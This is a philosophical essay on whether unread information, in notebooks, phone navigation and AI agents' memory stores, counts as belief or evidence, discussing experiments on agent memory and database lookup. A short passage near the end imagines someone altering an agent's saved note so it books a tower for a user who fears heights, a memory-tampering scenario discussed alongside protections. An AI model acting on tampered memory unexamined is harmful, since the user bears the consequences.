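The case that the conditions are necessary is better, at least for information that a person has not yet read. It assumes that unread information is part of someone's evidence only if the person already believes it, and that information outside the head can be a belief only if it meets the four conditions. If both assumptions hold, an unread file is evidence only for someone whose relation to it meets the conditions. But both are open to dispute. Clark and Chalmers themselves did not treat all four conditions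 as strict requirements for belief. If Gibbons is right, the note about the eggs affects what the man is justified in believing, although he has never read it, endorsed it or made a habit of consulting it.

The conditions are both necessary and sufficient only if a person's unread evidence exactly matches their extended beliefs. The two don't match on Williamson's account, which doesn't count false or baseless beliefs as evidence. A defender would have to show that meeting the conditions guarantees that a belief is justified, and Otto's dream makes that look hopeless.

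The conditions could also be neither necessary nor sufficient, for two different reasons. On Feldman's account and on Smithies's, Otto's shut notebook adds nothing to his evidence, however well he meets the conditions. On Gibbons's, the notebook can matter, but only because Otto is in a position to know what is in it. The conditions might still be a useful guide on Gibbons's view, because a person is often in a position to know information that is always at hand and easy to find. Easy availability would then matter much more than whether the person trusts the source automatically.

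## A driver using phone navigation: whether trust must be automatic

The condition of automatic endorsement says that Otto accepts what he retrieves without checking it first. Careful people often check a source before they rely on it, which seems to violate the condition. In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Isaac Record and Boaz Miller test the condition on a driver who uses satellite navigation on her phone. They chose a phone because Chalmers had written in 2011 that his iPhone met the conditions he and Clark had proposed, and Clark had agreed.

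The phone looks like a good candidate. The driver has it with her all day, and with some practice she can call up a route in seconds. Many people also believe whatever their phone shows them, but Record and Miller argue that skilled drivers don't and shouldn't.

### Driving with satellite navigation

Record and Miller take many of their facts from a 2012 study by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier. It describes the "normal natural troubles" of satellite navigation, which occur on ordinary trips with working equipment. The directions may end hundreds of metres from the destination. The system can get the direction of travel wrong if a passenger switches it on halfway along a motorway, and it usually lacks information about recent roadworks. At high speed an instruction may come too late to follow safely, and a driver who hasn't heard the next instruction may choose a lane that makes the turn impossible.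 Because the directions keep strictly to the law, they can take her round the block to reach a car park just across a solid line. Often the trouble is that she entered the wrong destination.

Experienced drivers cope through habits that Record and Miller call "practices of trust". They look over the route before setting off, compare the directions with road signs, and try out a new app on a road they know. When they leave the route to buy petrol, they ignore the repeated instructions to return to it.

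Some of these habits are compatible with automatic trust. A driver who glances at the screen to see that the phone is still on is only monitoring it. But when she compares an instruction with a street sign, Record and Miller say she is actively checking the instruction, because the sign is independent information.

The argument depends on how much of skilled driving is checking in this sense, and not all of its examples are convincing. A driver who ignores the directions while she detours to a petrol station doesn't doubt them, since they are still correct for her original destination. Looking for the sign for Elm Street may also be just part of following the instruction to turn there. Reading over the route for mistakes is a clearer case of checking.

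### A notebook under suspicion

Checking matters here because of a concession Clark made to the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* (2004), Sterelny objected that notebooks and similar tools are in a shared space, where other people can tamper with them. Rivals gain by deceiving one another, so anyone who stores information there has to guard it. Signals within the body need much less guarding, since natural selection has favoured reliable internal channels. Because of this difference, Sterelny argued that the tools are not part of a person's cognitive system.

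Clark replied that people don't guard against deception all the time. Viewers of a film clip often miss large changes to the scene while attending to something else, and stage magicians depend on this. He allowed that if Otto began to double-check his notebook, it would no longer "unproblematically count" as part of Otto's cognitive economy, but he thought such cases were rare.

Parsell (2006) defends Clark differently. Guarding against deception seems to take mental effort, which would make automatic endorsement difficult. Parsell argues that guarding need not add to this effort if a large network in the brain shares the work or the surroundings do it. For instance, a lock on Otto's notebook would protect it without Otto having to inspect each entry.

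Record and Miller point out that Clark could have answered Sterelny without conceding anything. A memory is still part of a person's mind when they doubt it, so by the parity principle Otto's notebook could remain part of his mind while he hesitated over a smudged entry. They infer that Clark cares more about trust than about parity. But they make his concession sound a little stronger than it was. When they quote it again, they leave out "unproblematically", and a notebook whose status as part of the mind is in question may still be part of the mind.

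### Three arguments against automatic trust

Record and Miller first argue that checking is common, contrary to what Clark expected. If skilled drivers check their directions, requiring automatic endorsement excludes them and admits drivers who follow directions blindly. Newspapers have reported such drivers ending up on railway tracks and in the sea. Record and Miller think a theory would be strange if it made the phone part of a credulous driver's mind but not of a responsible one's.

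One of their examples is less clear. In 2016 two Israeli soldiers using the navigation app Waze drove into a Palestinian refugee camp. A crowd nearly lynched them, and one Palestinian died in the operation to rescue them. A Waze official said the soldiers had turned off a setting for avoiding dangerous areas and had left the suggested route. If so, trusting the app too much was not the soldiers' only mistake.

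The second argument concerns stakes. Like some other philosophers, Record and Miller hold that the support a belief needs depends partly on what the believer stands to lose. A doctor about to operate needs more evidence that the operation is safe than someone watching it in a television drama. Driving is dangerous, so a driver has to check more than most people do. If checking removes a tool from the mind, then the same reliable phone could be part of a woman's mind while she walks around town but not while she drives.

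Not everyone accepts that higher stakes raise the standard for justified belief. The driver may already be justified in believing the directions and have only a practical reason to check them. Record and Miller insist that the duty to check concerns belief itself, but they note that their objection doesn't depend on this, because a driver who checks the directions only as a precaution still fails the condition that trust be automatic.

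Record and Miller's third argument starts from past endorsement. Otto accepted each entry in his notebook before he wrote it down, whereas the map on a phone comes from databases that companies and other users fill. They imagine Otto's twin Edgar, who has the same memory problems and seems to do just what Otto does when he finds the museum with a phone. If Edgar is responsible, he evaluates the directions before he sets off, because he has never accepted them before.

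Keeping the condition of past endorsement would exclude the phones that defenders of the extended mind want to include. Harry Halpin has suggested loosening it so that endorsement by other people is enough. Record and Miller reply that a person must sometimes vouch for a result personally, and that perhaps nobody has endorsed an algorithm's output, such as a map that shows different businesses to different users. If the condition is dropped, critics can object that people would count as believing far too much, and Record and Miller add that even more would then depend on the condition of trust.

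This argument seems weaker than the first. Otto can write an entry himself and still get it wrong, as Twin Otto did when he wrote down the wrong street. A map that thousands of drivers use and correct may need less checking than Otto's notebook.

### Checking without noticing

Clark (2015), in *What "Extended Me" Knows*, suggests that people can take care over their sources without consciously checking them. He was responding to Duncan Pritchard, who holds that a true belief is knowledge only if it comes from the believer's own cognitive ability. Clark thought this requirement created a dilemma for Otto. If Otto consciously checks that his notebook is reliable, he treats it as equipment, and it looks less like part of him. If he never checks, the accuracy of his beliefs seems to owe nothing to his ability, so they may not be knowledge.

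Clark's solution relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and estimates how reliable each source is. On a foggy day, for instance, the brain gives vision less weight. All this can happen without awareness.

Clark illustrates this with an example adapted from Pritchard. Temp forms his beliefs about the temperature from a broken thermometer, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Suppose the helper takes every Wednesday off. After enough failures, Temp's brain might associate Wednesdays with bad readings, and he would stop attending to the thermometer on those days without noticing that he distrusted it. Clark argues that the same mechanisms can assess what Otto reads in his notebook. Otto would then be taking care over his source without ever becoming suspicious of the notebook.

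Record and Miller answer that unconscious processes can't do everything responsibility requires. They draw on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, conscious reasoning. Someone who unconsciously produced the right answers to hard sums could not explain or justify them. Similarly, they argue, a driver must sometimes work out what is wrong with a route, not just sense that something is. They acknowledge that this two-system theory is contested, but say they need only the claim that the processes Clark describes can't produce a reasoned response.

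For most driving this is too demanding. A driver who feels uneasy, slows down and turns back has dealt with a bad route well, even if she can't say what bothered her. Clark's mechanism has a more serious limit, which is that it learns from failure. Temp had a long run of bad Wednesdays to learn from, but a driver who has typed in the wrong address for the first time has no such history, so she needs to read the address again.

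Clark accepts that conscious checking is useful. If a calculator's answer is far from his rough estimate, he may ask himself whether he pressed the wrong key, and he agrees that people usually need to take conscious care with a new tool. But he thinks the tool is less clearly part of their minds while they are doing so.

### Distrusting an accurate memory

If automatic endorsement is a condition of belief in general, it should apply to memories as well as notebooks. In the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Aizawa tests this with a man called Dotto. When Dotto sees a face, the right name always comes to mind, but he never trusts it. By the third condition, Aizawa says, Dotto has no memory of anyone's name, which seems plainly wrong.

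In the discussion below the post, Aizawa adds a version in which the man trusts his memory for faces until a science article wrongly convinces him that such memories are unreliable. It is hard to believe that reading the article took those memories away. Aizawa also compares Dan with Doubting Dan. The two recall lists of nonsense syllables equally well in a psychologist's experiment, so Doubting Dan's memory is as good as Dan's, even though he is sure that he is getting everything wrong.

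Chalmers repeated that the conditions were not strict requirements, and explained that he and Clark used "endorse" to mean, roughly, believing something while thinking of it. Daniel Weiskopf suggested that Dotto remembers the name without believing that it is the person's name, which seems the best description of the case. If so, automatic endorsement can still matter for belief even though memory doesn't require it. Another participant cited Gilbert's psychological work, according to which people accept a thought by default and need effort to reject it, so Dotto is not a normal thinker.

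Weiskopf's answer does not settle what evidence Dotto has. Suppose Dotto sees a woman at a party, the name "Betty" comes to mind, and he knows that names that come to him this way have always been right. He then has good evidence that she is Betty, and it is unreasonable for him to refuse to believe it. If distrust could remove the name from his evidence, he could make his refusal reasonable just by being stubborn. The man who read the article differs from Dotto because he has a reason to doubt his memory, even if it is a misleading one.

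### What unquestioning trust is for

People would get very little done if they checked everything. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that one kind of trust exists largely so that they don't have to. People who trust a source on some subject in this sense are disposed to accept its information at once and to resist questioning whether to do so. They can trust a calendar, a climbing rope or the ground in this way, as well as a person.

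New climbers often know that the rope is safe but worry about it anyway, which leaves them less attention for the climb. The trainer Arno Ilgner has them fall on purpose, repeatedly, until falling bores them. Nguyen says that they trust the rope only then. People rely on memory in a similar way, since nobody could follow a long chain of reasoning while rechecking every earlier step. Trust lets people use outside tools with the same ease. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without asking who added each item or why.

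The disposition can survive some questioning. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may doubt one claim about a cast list and still accept the rest without question. If this is right, Otto could double-check a smudged entry and still trust his notebook, so Clark's concession should apply only to a general loss of trust. Nguyen also allows people to question a source before they come to trust it. A driver who tests a new app on a familiar road may be coming to trust it automatically, though Record and Miller count the test among her practices of trust.

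Trust is useful because it is easy, but that ease also lets errors spread. If a software fault added something to the shopping list, Nguyen would probably buy it. A search engine's ranking can change without users knowing, and may depend on components from many other organisations. Nguyen describes a technological form of gullibility, in which people build new tools into their thinking too readily.

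Trust in this sense explains why people stop looking for problems, but it doesn't guarantee that there are none. Nguyen says that someone who trusts a source will resist some considerations that would normally count against believing it. That may be a sensible way to save attention, but those considerations can still be evidence, and ignoring them doesn't make the source more accurate.

### Dropping the condition or reading it as a default

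A source can be good evidence because someone checks it. Suppose 5 of every 100 instructions from a phone are wrong, and a driver who compares them with the road signs catches 4 of those 5 without rejecting any correct ones. She accepts 96 instructions, 1 of which is wrong. A driver who accepts all 100 accepts 5 wrong ones. The driver who checks has better grounds for what she believes, but only the driver who doesn't check meets the condition of automatic endorsement.

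One remedy is to drop the trust condition, as Record and Miller recommend. This would be awkward for a theory of belief, because a man who always carried a tabloid and constantly consulted it for amusement might count as believing every word, even if he thought it was all lies. Tom Roberts has proposed a requirement that might replace trust. He suggests that people believe what is in a device only if they can take responsibility for it. A mathematician skilled with a calculating device can do so, but someone who doesn't understand how the information came about can't. Record and Miller are sympathetic, but they think responsible people would often have to treat stored information sceptically, so Roberts's requirement conflicts with automatic trust.

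Dropping the condition is much less awkward for a theory of evidence. The tabloid's reports may be weak evidence, or none, because the paper is unreliable, and the man's contempt for it doesn't change that. Dotto keeps his evidence about Betty, and the careful driver loses no evidence by checking. Carter and Kallestrup's requirement that there be a good reason to trust the source could then exclude bad sources.

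The other remedy is to keep the condition but read it as acceptance by default, so that a person accepts what the source provides unless there are signs of error. Clark's later wording, "more-or-less automatically", leaves room for this. Clark also discusses a similar view about knowledge held by Orestis Palermos. Palermos argues that people may trust their cognitive abilities if they meet no reason for distrust and those abilities are connected well enough for them to notice when something goes wrong. Clark would drop the requirement that they be able to notice it consciously.

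Acceptance by default answers much of the complaint about credulous drivers. A man who would accept directions into the sea, despite the very clear sign of error in front of him, doesn't meet the condition because he lacks the required sensitivity to mistakes. An alert driver who believes the phone until road signs contradict it does meet the condition. So would an AI model told by its developers to accept search results unless they looked suspicious, but a model told to verify every result would fit the condition less easily.

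Routine checks make it hard to require automatic trust of human beings, too. Record and Miller consider the reply that a skilled driver automatically trusts an instruction taken together with her check of the street signs, even if she doesn't trust the instruction alone. They wouldn't object to this, but they regard it as a dramatic reinterpretation of automatic trust. They add that people sometimes have to stop acting automatically. Before take-off and landing, even if nothing seems wrong, one pilot goes through a checklist while another makes each check and confirms the result aloud, so that both are fully aware of any problem.

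Combining the instruction with the check also doesn't help with information that nobody has retrieved yet. A driver who checks every instruction against the signs has no checked result to trust until she has looked at them, and she isn't willing to act on the phone's directions before then. If automatic endorsement means acceptance by default, those directions aren't yet among her extended beliefs. They could still be part of her evidence, since her caution doesn't make the phone less reliable. Acceptance by default is therefore the better remedy if the conditions are meant to identify beliefs, but a test for evidence would do better to replace automatic endorsement with a requirement that there be a good reason to rely on the source.

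## Notes an agent saves for itself

The entries in Otto's notebook are ones he wrote himself, unlike the directions on a driver's phone, which come from other people. The closest counterpart to the notebook among AI agents is a store where an agent saves notes as it works and reads them later.

Suppose an agent is helping a woman plan a trip. Early on, she mentions that she can't bear heights, and the agent saves this in its notes. After a long discussion, her message has dropped out of the agent's context window. She asks it to book somewhere nice for the last evening, and it reserves a table at the top of a tower without checking its notes. If the unread note was part of its evidence, the agent had a strong reason not to book that table, but otherwise it only failed to check its notes.

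Agents need such notes because everything kept in the context window adds computation at every step, when the model processes the whole window again. The model also often overlooks facts in the middle of a long text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists user preferences, earlier attempts at a task and resolved ambiguities among the things designers move into outside memory. It compares this memory to a shopping list, which lets shoppers recognise what they need instead of having to remember it.

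### Availability as a limit on delay

In *Memory in the Loop*, Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi treat constancy and easy availability largely as a matter of speed. An agent works in steps, each a single run of the model that takes about a second. A store on a distant server takes about 110 milliseconds to answer. The delays add up if the agent consults it at every step, so designers often allow only one search per exchange with the user. A store inside the agent's own program answers in about a tenth of a millisecond. Khan and Lipizzi argue that a store this fast can become part of the agent's working memory, while a slow one remains an outside service.

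They express the limit as a formula. Let r be the time the model spends reasoning at each step, c the time one look-up takes, and b the largest share of the total time that the designer will give to memory. An agent that makes f look-ups per step spends f × c on memory, out of a total of r + f × c. Setting that share equal to b and solving for f gives the number of look-ups it can afford at each step:

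f = (b / (1 − b)) × (r / c)

If b is 0.1 and r is one second, memory can take about 111 milliseconds per step. A look-up in the fast store takes 0.1166 milliseconds, including the time to convert the query into the numbers used to search the store, so the agent has time for about 953 look-ups per step. If the store is in the cloud and an online service converts the query, a look-up takes about 312 milliseconds. The agent then has time for only 0.36 look-ups per step, so it has to ration them. Most of this delay comes from converting the query. Even with the fast store, an agent using the online conversion service would have time for only 0.55 look-ups per step.

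Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether delay changes what an agent does. They had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, sort 24 security alerts over four turns. Half of the alerts were reworded copies of earlier ones, and the models could see only the last four exchanges, so the originals had often dropped out of view. Whenever a model decided to investigate an alert, the harness searched a store of past investigations and cancelled any repeat. The harness could search for up to 100 milliseconds per turn, after which it let the remaining decisions through unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi slowed the store by different amounts and tested each model on five sets of alerts at each speed.

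| Delay added to each look-up | Average look-ups within the budget | Average repeated investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8 to 9 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

Without the store, the models recognised only about 5 of the 12 repeats. The store gave correct answers at every speed, so the delay did harm only by making the harness skip checks. Khan developed the fast store they used, but the result doesn't depend on its exact speed, since an extra 5 milliseconds caused no repeats.

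The result depends on the tight budget. If each of the six alerts in a turn takes about a second, 100 milliseconds is less than 2% of the turn. The 10% share in the formula would come to about 667 milliseconds, roughly enough for six look-ups at 110 milliseconds each. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the budget to 500 milliseconds at the longest delay, GPT-5 nano's repeats fell from 7.2 to 1.6. They also tried loading the stored investigations into the context window once at the start of each turn. This did nearly as well as the fastest store, with 0.4 to 0.6 repeats, but it can't catch repeats of work the agent did earlier in the same turn.

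However, Otto's case shows that the formula is a poor guide to what an agent believes. Finding a page takes him several seconds, so even if he gave half his time to the notebook, he could not look something up at every step. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and classify the notebook as long-term memory, which they say fits Clark and Chalmers's treatment of its entries as standing beliefs. A store can therefore fail their test for working memory and still hold standing beliefs, the kind that matter for unread notes. Clark and Chalmers asked that the information be available "without difficulty", and Lucy's slow memory met that standard.

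Under the formula, the result also depends on the model's speed. At 110 milliseconds per look-up, the formula allows about one look-up for a model that takes a second per step. It allows only a tenth of one for a model ten times as fast, although the same notes take no longer to read. Khan and Lipizzi accept this for working memory, which they define relative to the thinker's pace. The same dependence would be very odd for evidence, because the travel agent would lose its evidence about the woman's fear of heights when its developer installed a faster model. For evidence, easy availability should mean that the agent can find the note with little effort compared with the rest of the task.

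### Notes the agent never reads

Constancy requires regular use as well as constant access, since Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook. Another experiment in *Memory in the Loop* shows that an agent can keep good notes and still often act without consulting them.

The experiment used a six-turn conversation about a trip. The user stated five lasting constraints in the first three turns and asked the agent to list them at the end. The agent could see only the last four messages, so the constraints were no longer visible by then. Khan and Lipizzi tested four models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, five times each in every condition. Without a store, the models recalled none of the constraints in any run, even when they were told in their instructions that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and recalling notes, the models recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8 constraints,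 depending on the model.

The store kept all 244 notes that the agents saved, including every constraint missing from their answers. But each agent searched it only once, when the user asked for the list, and the tool returned at most eight notes. The agents couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved the same constraints again in new words, in some cases four times. These copies displaced other constraints from the search results. In all twenty runs, the agent's answer contained exactly the constraints that its search had returned.

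Khan and Lipizzi tested this explanation by changing only the saving step. Before each save, the harness searched for a similar note and, if it found one, skipped the save without telling the model. This blocked 109 duplicates and no new facts, and the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Two of the twenty runs still missed a constraint. In one, the agent never tried to save the constraint about heights. In the other, the check failed to match paraphrases such as "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian", and extra notes again pushed a constraint out. When Khan and Lipizzi later repeated the experiment, the smallest model did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched the store.

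Some agents were also told to end every reply with a list of all the constraints so far, and they scored five out of five every time. The extended-mind conditions aren't needed here, because the constraints are always in the context window. But over 25 turns, repeating the constraints cost 23 to 58% more than running the agent with no memory, while the store with the duplicate check cost 0 to 26% more.

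### Consulting notes and trusting them

Khan and Lipizzi seem mistaken in describing the single search as a failure of automatic endorsement. The agents included every constraint they retrieved in their answers, so they apparently accepted what they read. They didn't consult the store often or thoroughly enough, which is a failure of constancy. Clark's later list also separates consulting from endorsement.

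Khan and Lipizzi recognize that consulting the notes is part of the constancy condition, but they group it with endorsement because both depend on the harness. They also equate endorsement with a requirement in Zachary Mainen's "Library Theorem" that the agent use its store instead of relying on what the model already seems to know.

But an agent can trust notes it rarely reads, as the trip planners did, and a person can constantly consult a source without trusting it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should use language models in this second way, so that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Too little use and too little trust also need different remedies. A second search might well have found the constraint the trip planners missed, but more trust would not have helped them.

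Khan and Lipizzi say that the alert-sorting system meets the conditions by design, because the harness checks the store before every investigation and acts on the result. This is reasonable if the agent includes the harness. If the agent is only the model, it is much less clear that the agent accepts anything from the store, because the harness overrides the model's decision to investigate.

It is harder to say whether a missing constraint was part of the agent's evidence when it gave its incomplete list. The conditions describe the agent's relation to a whole store, but a search returns only some of the notes in it. Over the twenty runs with the original store, the agents retrieved 82 of the 100 constraints. Clark and Chalmers would have hesitated to say that Lucy believed the address if she had struggled to remember it, with mixed success. The agents' success looks similarly mixed, but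 a search for "heights" would probably have returned the missing note at once, without a struggle.

So it seems better to judge separately whether each note was available to the agent. A note was available if a sensible search would have found it, even though the agent's usual search missed it. In that case, the incomplete list was a mistake about evidence the agent already had. A note that no sensible search would find was not available, even if the agent wrote it and keeps it in the same store.

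### Whether close connection is enough

An agent could consult its notes at every step without the notes being part of its mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of concluding that something is part of a thinker just because it is closely connected to one. They joke that on his view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, nerve cells are closely connected to the muscles they control but aren't part of them.

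Adams and Aizawa argue that a process's own nature determines whether it is cognitive. It must have meaning that doesn't come from convention, and it must work in the ways characteristic of thinking, which as far as anyone knows happen only in brains. If they are right, measuring how quickly or how often an agent reads its notes could not show that the notes are part of its mind.

In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. The notebook needn't think, because the connection is meant to make it part of a larger system that does. He adds that some connection has to matter, because it is hard to see what else could determine which thinker a part belongs to.

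Khan and Lipizzi accept that close connection alone proves nothing. They make the more limited claim that a store the agent reads and writes within a single step should count as working memory. Researchers already call the context window working memory because of the job it does, and such a store does the same job. Khan and Lipizzi admit that this argument assumes functionalism, but note that readers who reject functionalism can still accept all their measurements.

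This reply shows at most that the store and the context window have the same status. Adams and Aizawa could say that neither is part of a mind, since they think personal computers process information differently from brains. Still, the store and the context window are more alike than Otto's notebook and his brain. An agent's note can be the same string of words in both places, whereas the ink in the notebook is very unlike the state of Otto's brain after he reads it.

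The objection also matters less for evidence than for belief. On Gibbons's view, the note on the fridge affects what the man is justified in believing about the eggs, even though nobody would call it part of his mind. Someone persuaded by Adams and Aizawa could not use the claim that the agent's notes are extended beliefs to argue that they are evidence. But they could still say that the travel agent had evidence of the woman's fear of heights, because one search would have found it.

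### Saved because the agent accepted it

Of the conditions, past endorsement most clearly separates an agent's own notes from a database that other people filled. Khan and Lipizzi set it aside because Clark and Chalmers were unsure of it themselves.

Taken literally, the requirement of conscious endorsement means that an agent's notes can count as its beliefs only if language models are conscious, which is an open question. If two agents saved the same notes and used them in the same way, but only one agent was conscious, only that one could believe the information in its notes. That would be a strange result for a theory on which information counts as a belief because of the role it plays.

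A functional reading avoids this problem. An entry meets the condition if the agent saved it because it had accepted the information. Accepting information here means relying on it in reasoning and planning, and giving it as an answer when asked. When the woman says she is vegetarian, the agent starts suggesting vegetarian restaurants and records her diet in a note. It would not have saved that note if it hadn't accepted what she said.

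Other entries in the same store may fail the condition. Some harnesses automatically log every message and search result, whether or not the agent accepts them. An agent may also write down a guess to test later. Sometimes it records a stronger claim than it accepted. If the woman says that a friend may have paid for the hotel and the agent writes "hotel paid", the note records a claim that the agent never accepted. When the agent reads the note a week later, it can't tell that the payment was uncertain.

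Developers may also replace the model between sessions, so that the new model reads notes its predecessor accepted. If the agent is the model and harness together, it has arguably endorsed those notes itself, much as people still count as the authors of their old diaries. If the agent is only the model, a different agent wrote them.

A note can meet the condition without being good evidence, because an agent can accept something for a bad reason, as Otto did with his dreamt address. But an agent's acceptance often matters because the agent can no longer see its original reasons. Suppose it reads a long rental contract and notes that the deposit is due two weeks before arrival. By the next day, the contract has left its context window and only the note remains. The note is good evidence if the agent read the contract correctly and worthless if it made the date up, but it looks the same in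 both cases. If the agent also saved where the date came from, it could check the date before sending any money.

### Entries the agent did not write

Clark and Chalmers don't think there is a categorical answer to whether Otto believes the new information when someone has tampered with his notebook. A false entry that he hasn't noticed can meet their first three conditions, because he always uses the notebook, can find the entry easily and would accept it on sight. It fails only the fourth, that he endorsed the information in the past, and they doubted that belief requires this, partly because of similar cases of memory tampering.

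Clark thinks what matters is how vulnerable the store is in normal circumstances, and that the precautions people take are a good guide to this. If Otto doesn't worry about tricksters who copy his handwriting, his notebook is perhaps as secure as it needs to be.

An agent's trust in its notes is less reassuring than Otto's trust in his notebook. Otto has lived with his notebook for years, and his caution presumably reflects what has happened to it. An agent's willingness to accept its notes may come from training that had nothing to do with the store it now uses. Its notes are all plain text, so it has no handwriting to recognise. Once its earlier messages have left the context window, it can't remember which notes it wrote. If other people or programs can change the store, the agent can't tell from the text alone which entries it once accepted.

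Suppose someone changes the travel agent's note about the woman's fear of heights to "loves heights". If the first three conditions are enough for belief, the agent believes that she loves heights even before it reads the note. But if only known facts are evidence, the false entry isn't evidence, just as Twin Otto's wrong address isn't. After reading the note, the agent would have as evidence, at most, the fact that its notes contain this entry. That might make booking the tower reasonable if the agent had good reason to trust its notes and saw no sign of interference. The change also removed the original entry, so the agent has lost its evidence of her fear, just as Inga would lose a memory if a surgeon removed it.

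If an agent learns that someone has altered 3 of its 50 notes, it has a reason to doubt the other 47, even though they are genuine. That reason makes them weaker evidence, even if the agent goes on trusting them without double-checking. If the agent became suspicious for no reason, its notes would be as good evidence as before.

Developers can protect an agent's notes by limiting who can change the store and having the harness record who wrote each entry. They may also be able to solve a problem that Carter and Kallestrup raised for Otto, who can store a reason for trusting his notebook only in the notebook itself. Developers can put the agent's reason for trusting its notes in the instructions that the harness adds to the context window at every step, so that it doesn't come from the notes. It is a good reason if the developers have kept the store secure.

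## A database whose contents the model partly knows

An agent's own notes mostly record things it once accepted. The entries in a reference work or a company's records come from other people, so they fail the disputed condition of past endorsement. They also raise a problem that Otto's notebook does not, because a language model may already have learned some of their contents in training.

Suppose an agent answers questions for a large company and can consult the company's records. The model learned the head office's address in training, because thousands of websites list it, but its training data didn't include the name of the firm that owns the company's warehouse. The head office moved last month, and the records give the new address. The agent looks up the warehouse's owner when someone asks, but when a courier asks where the head office is, it gives the old address without checking the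 records.

### How an index makes an entry easy to reach

The context window is limited, so an agent has to read a large database a page at a time. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) works out how many pages it must read to find one entry. If the pages are in no particular order, the agent can't know what is on a page before opening it. In a database of N pages, finding the entry takes at most N reads, and (N + 1)/2 on average.

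An index shortens the search because each index page divides the remaining pages into groups and lists what each group covers. If there are b groups, reading one index page leaves the agent with 1/b of the pages to consider. To find one page among N, the agent therefore reads about log_b N index pages (the number of times N can be divided by b before reaching 1) and then the page it wants.

An encyclopedia might have 1,000 pages and an index whose pages each list ten groups. To find the entry on Marseille, the agent opens the top index page, which narrows the search to 100 pages. A second index page narrows it to 10 and a third to 1, so the agent reaches the entry on its fourth read. Without the index, it would need about 500 reads on average. For a million pages, it would need seven reads with the index and about half a million without it.

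Easy availability therefore depends partly on how people have organised the database. Khan and Lipizzi's limit on delay applied to a single look-up, but even a fast database is hard to use if the agent needs hundreds of look-ups to find anything. An agent searching an unordered archive is like Lucy struggling to recall the address.

An index also helps with some questions more than others. If the company indexes its staff list by name, the agent can quickly find which office Maria Silva uses. To find who uses office 214, it may have to read the whole list, even though the same entry contains the answer.

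### Looking up random entries

Mainen tested the theory with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The agent received a key and had to find the matching value, using tool calls to open pages of ten entries each. In the first experiment the keys were random numbers and the values were random four-letter strings, which the model could not have learned in training.

The pages were either in random order or sorted by key. Some agents with sorted pages also had an index of the keys on each page. Others had an index that Mainen had shuffled so that it led to the wrong pages. The table gives the median number of pages read, with accuracy in brackets.

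| Entries | Random order | Sorted, no index | Correct index | Wrong index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 3 (94%) |
| 100 | 6 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 6 (88%) |
| 200 | 9 (98%) | 7 (100%) | 1 (94%) | 11 (74%) |
| 500 | 21 (94%) | 21 (97%) | 1 (94%) | 15.5 (58%) |

With a correct index, the agent read a median of one page at every database size Mainen tried with it, up to 2,000 entries. This count excludes the index, which the agent also had to read and which grew with the database. Mainen therefore also tried a two-level index, with a master index of sections and a separate index for each section of ten pages. With that index, the median was two pages at 5,000 entries.

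The index reduced computation by even more, because the pages the agent has read stay in its context window. At 2,000 entries, the agent used a median of about 914,000 tokens (short pieces of text) without an index and 6,000 with one.

When the pages were sorted, GPT-4o-mini tried to search by opening a page in the middle, ruling out half the database and repeating. But in larger databases it lost track of where it was and ended up reading page after page. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, used the same method well and needed only 5 pages to search 500 entries. So the same entry can be easier to reach for one agent than for another with the same tools.

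### Entries the model already knew

Mainen repeated the task with two other kinds of content. In one, each item's value was its own number, so the value of item 247 was 247. The model could have guessed these values, but it read exactly one page every time and was always right. In the other, the keys were English words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene", and the values were one-sentence encyclopedia facts about topics that almost certainly appeared in the model's training data.

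With the encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, accuracy fell from 90% at 100 entries to 27% at 200, and was 43% at 500. At 200 entries, the median number of pages read was zero. Mainen's explanation is that the model recognised the topics and began generating answers from its weights instead of following the index. In 22 of the 30 runs at that size, it kept generating until it reached its limit of 100,000 tokens.

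This is a striking failure of constancy, since the database was well organised and consulting it was the whole task. But the evidence is narrower than Mainen's explanation suggests. An accuracy of 27% is 8 runs out of 30, the same number that stayed within the limit. So every run that finished seems to have given the right answer, and the others failed because the agent never finished.

Familiarity can't be the only cause either. With a one-level index and the same 200 encyclopedia entries, the agent read a median of one page and was right in every run. The trouble arose when familiar content was combined with a longer look-up procedure. Mainen tested GPT-5.4 only on random entries, where it was right every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would also bypass the encyclopedia.

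There is better evidence that newer models consult a source for only some questions. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models a web search tool and 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about facts in news reports from two days in November 2025, which were probably not in the models' training data. The other half were about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional weapons.

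GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Grok had an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini behaved almost identically without it. Skipping the search was sensible, because both models got at least 99% of the familiar questions right from their weights alone.

Mistral Small did much worse, searching on only 20% of the news questions. It was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it searched, but on 90 of the 152 where it didn't, it chose "not enough information". By Clark's version of constancy, it should have searched before choosing that answer.

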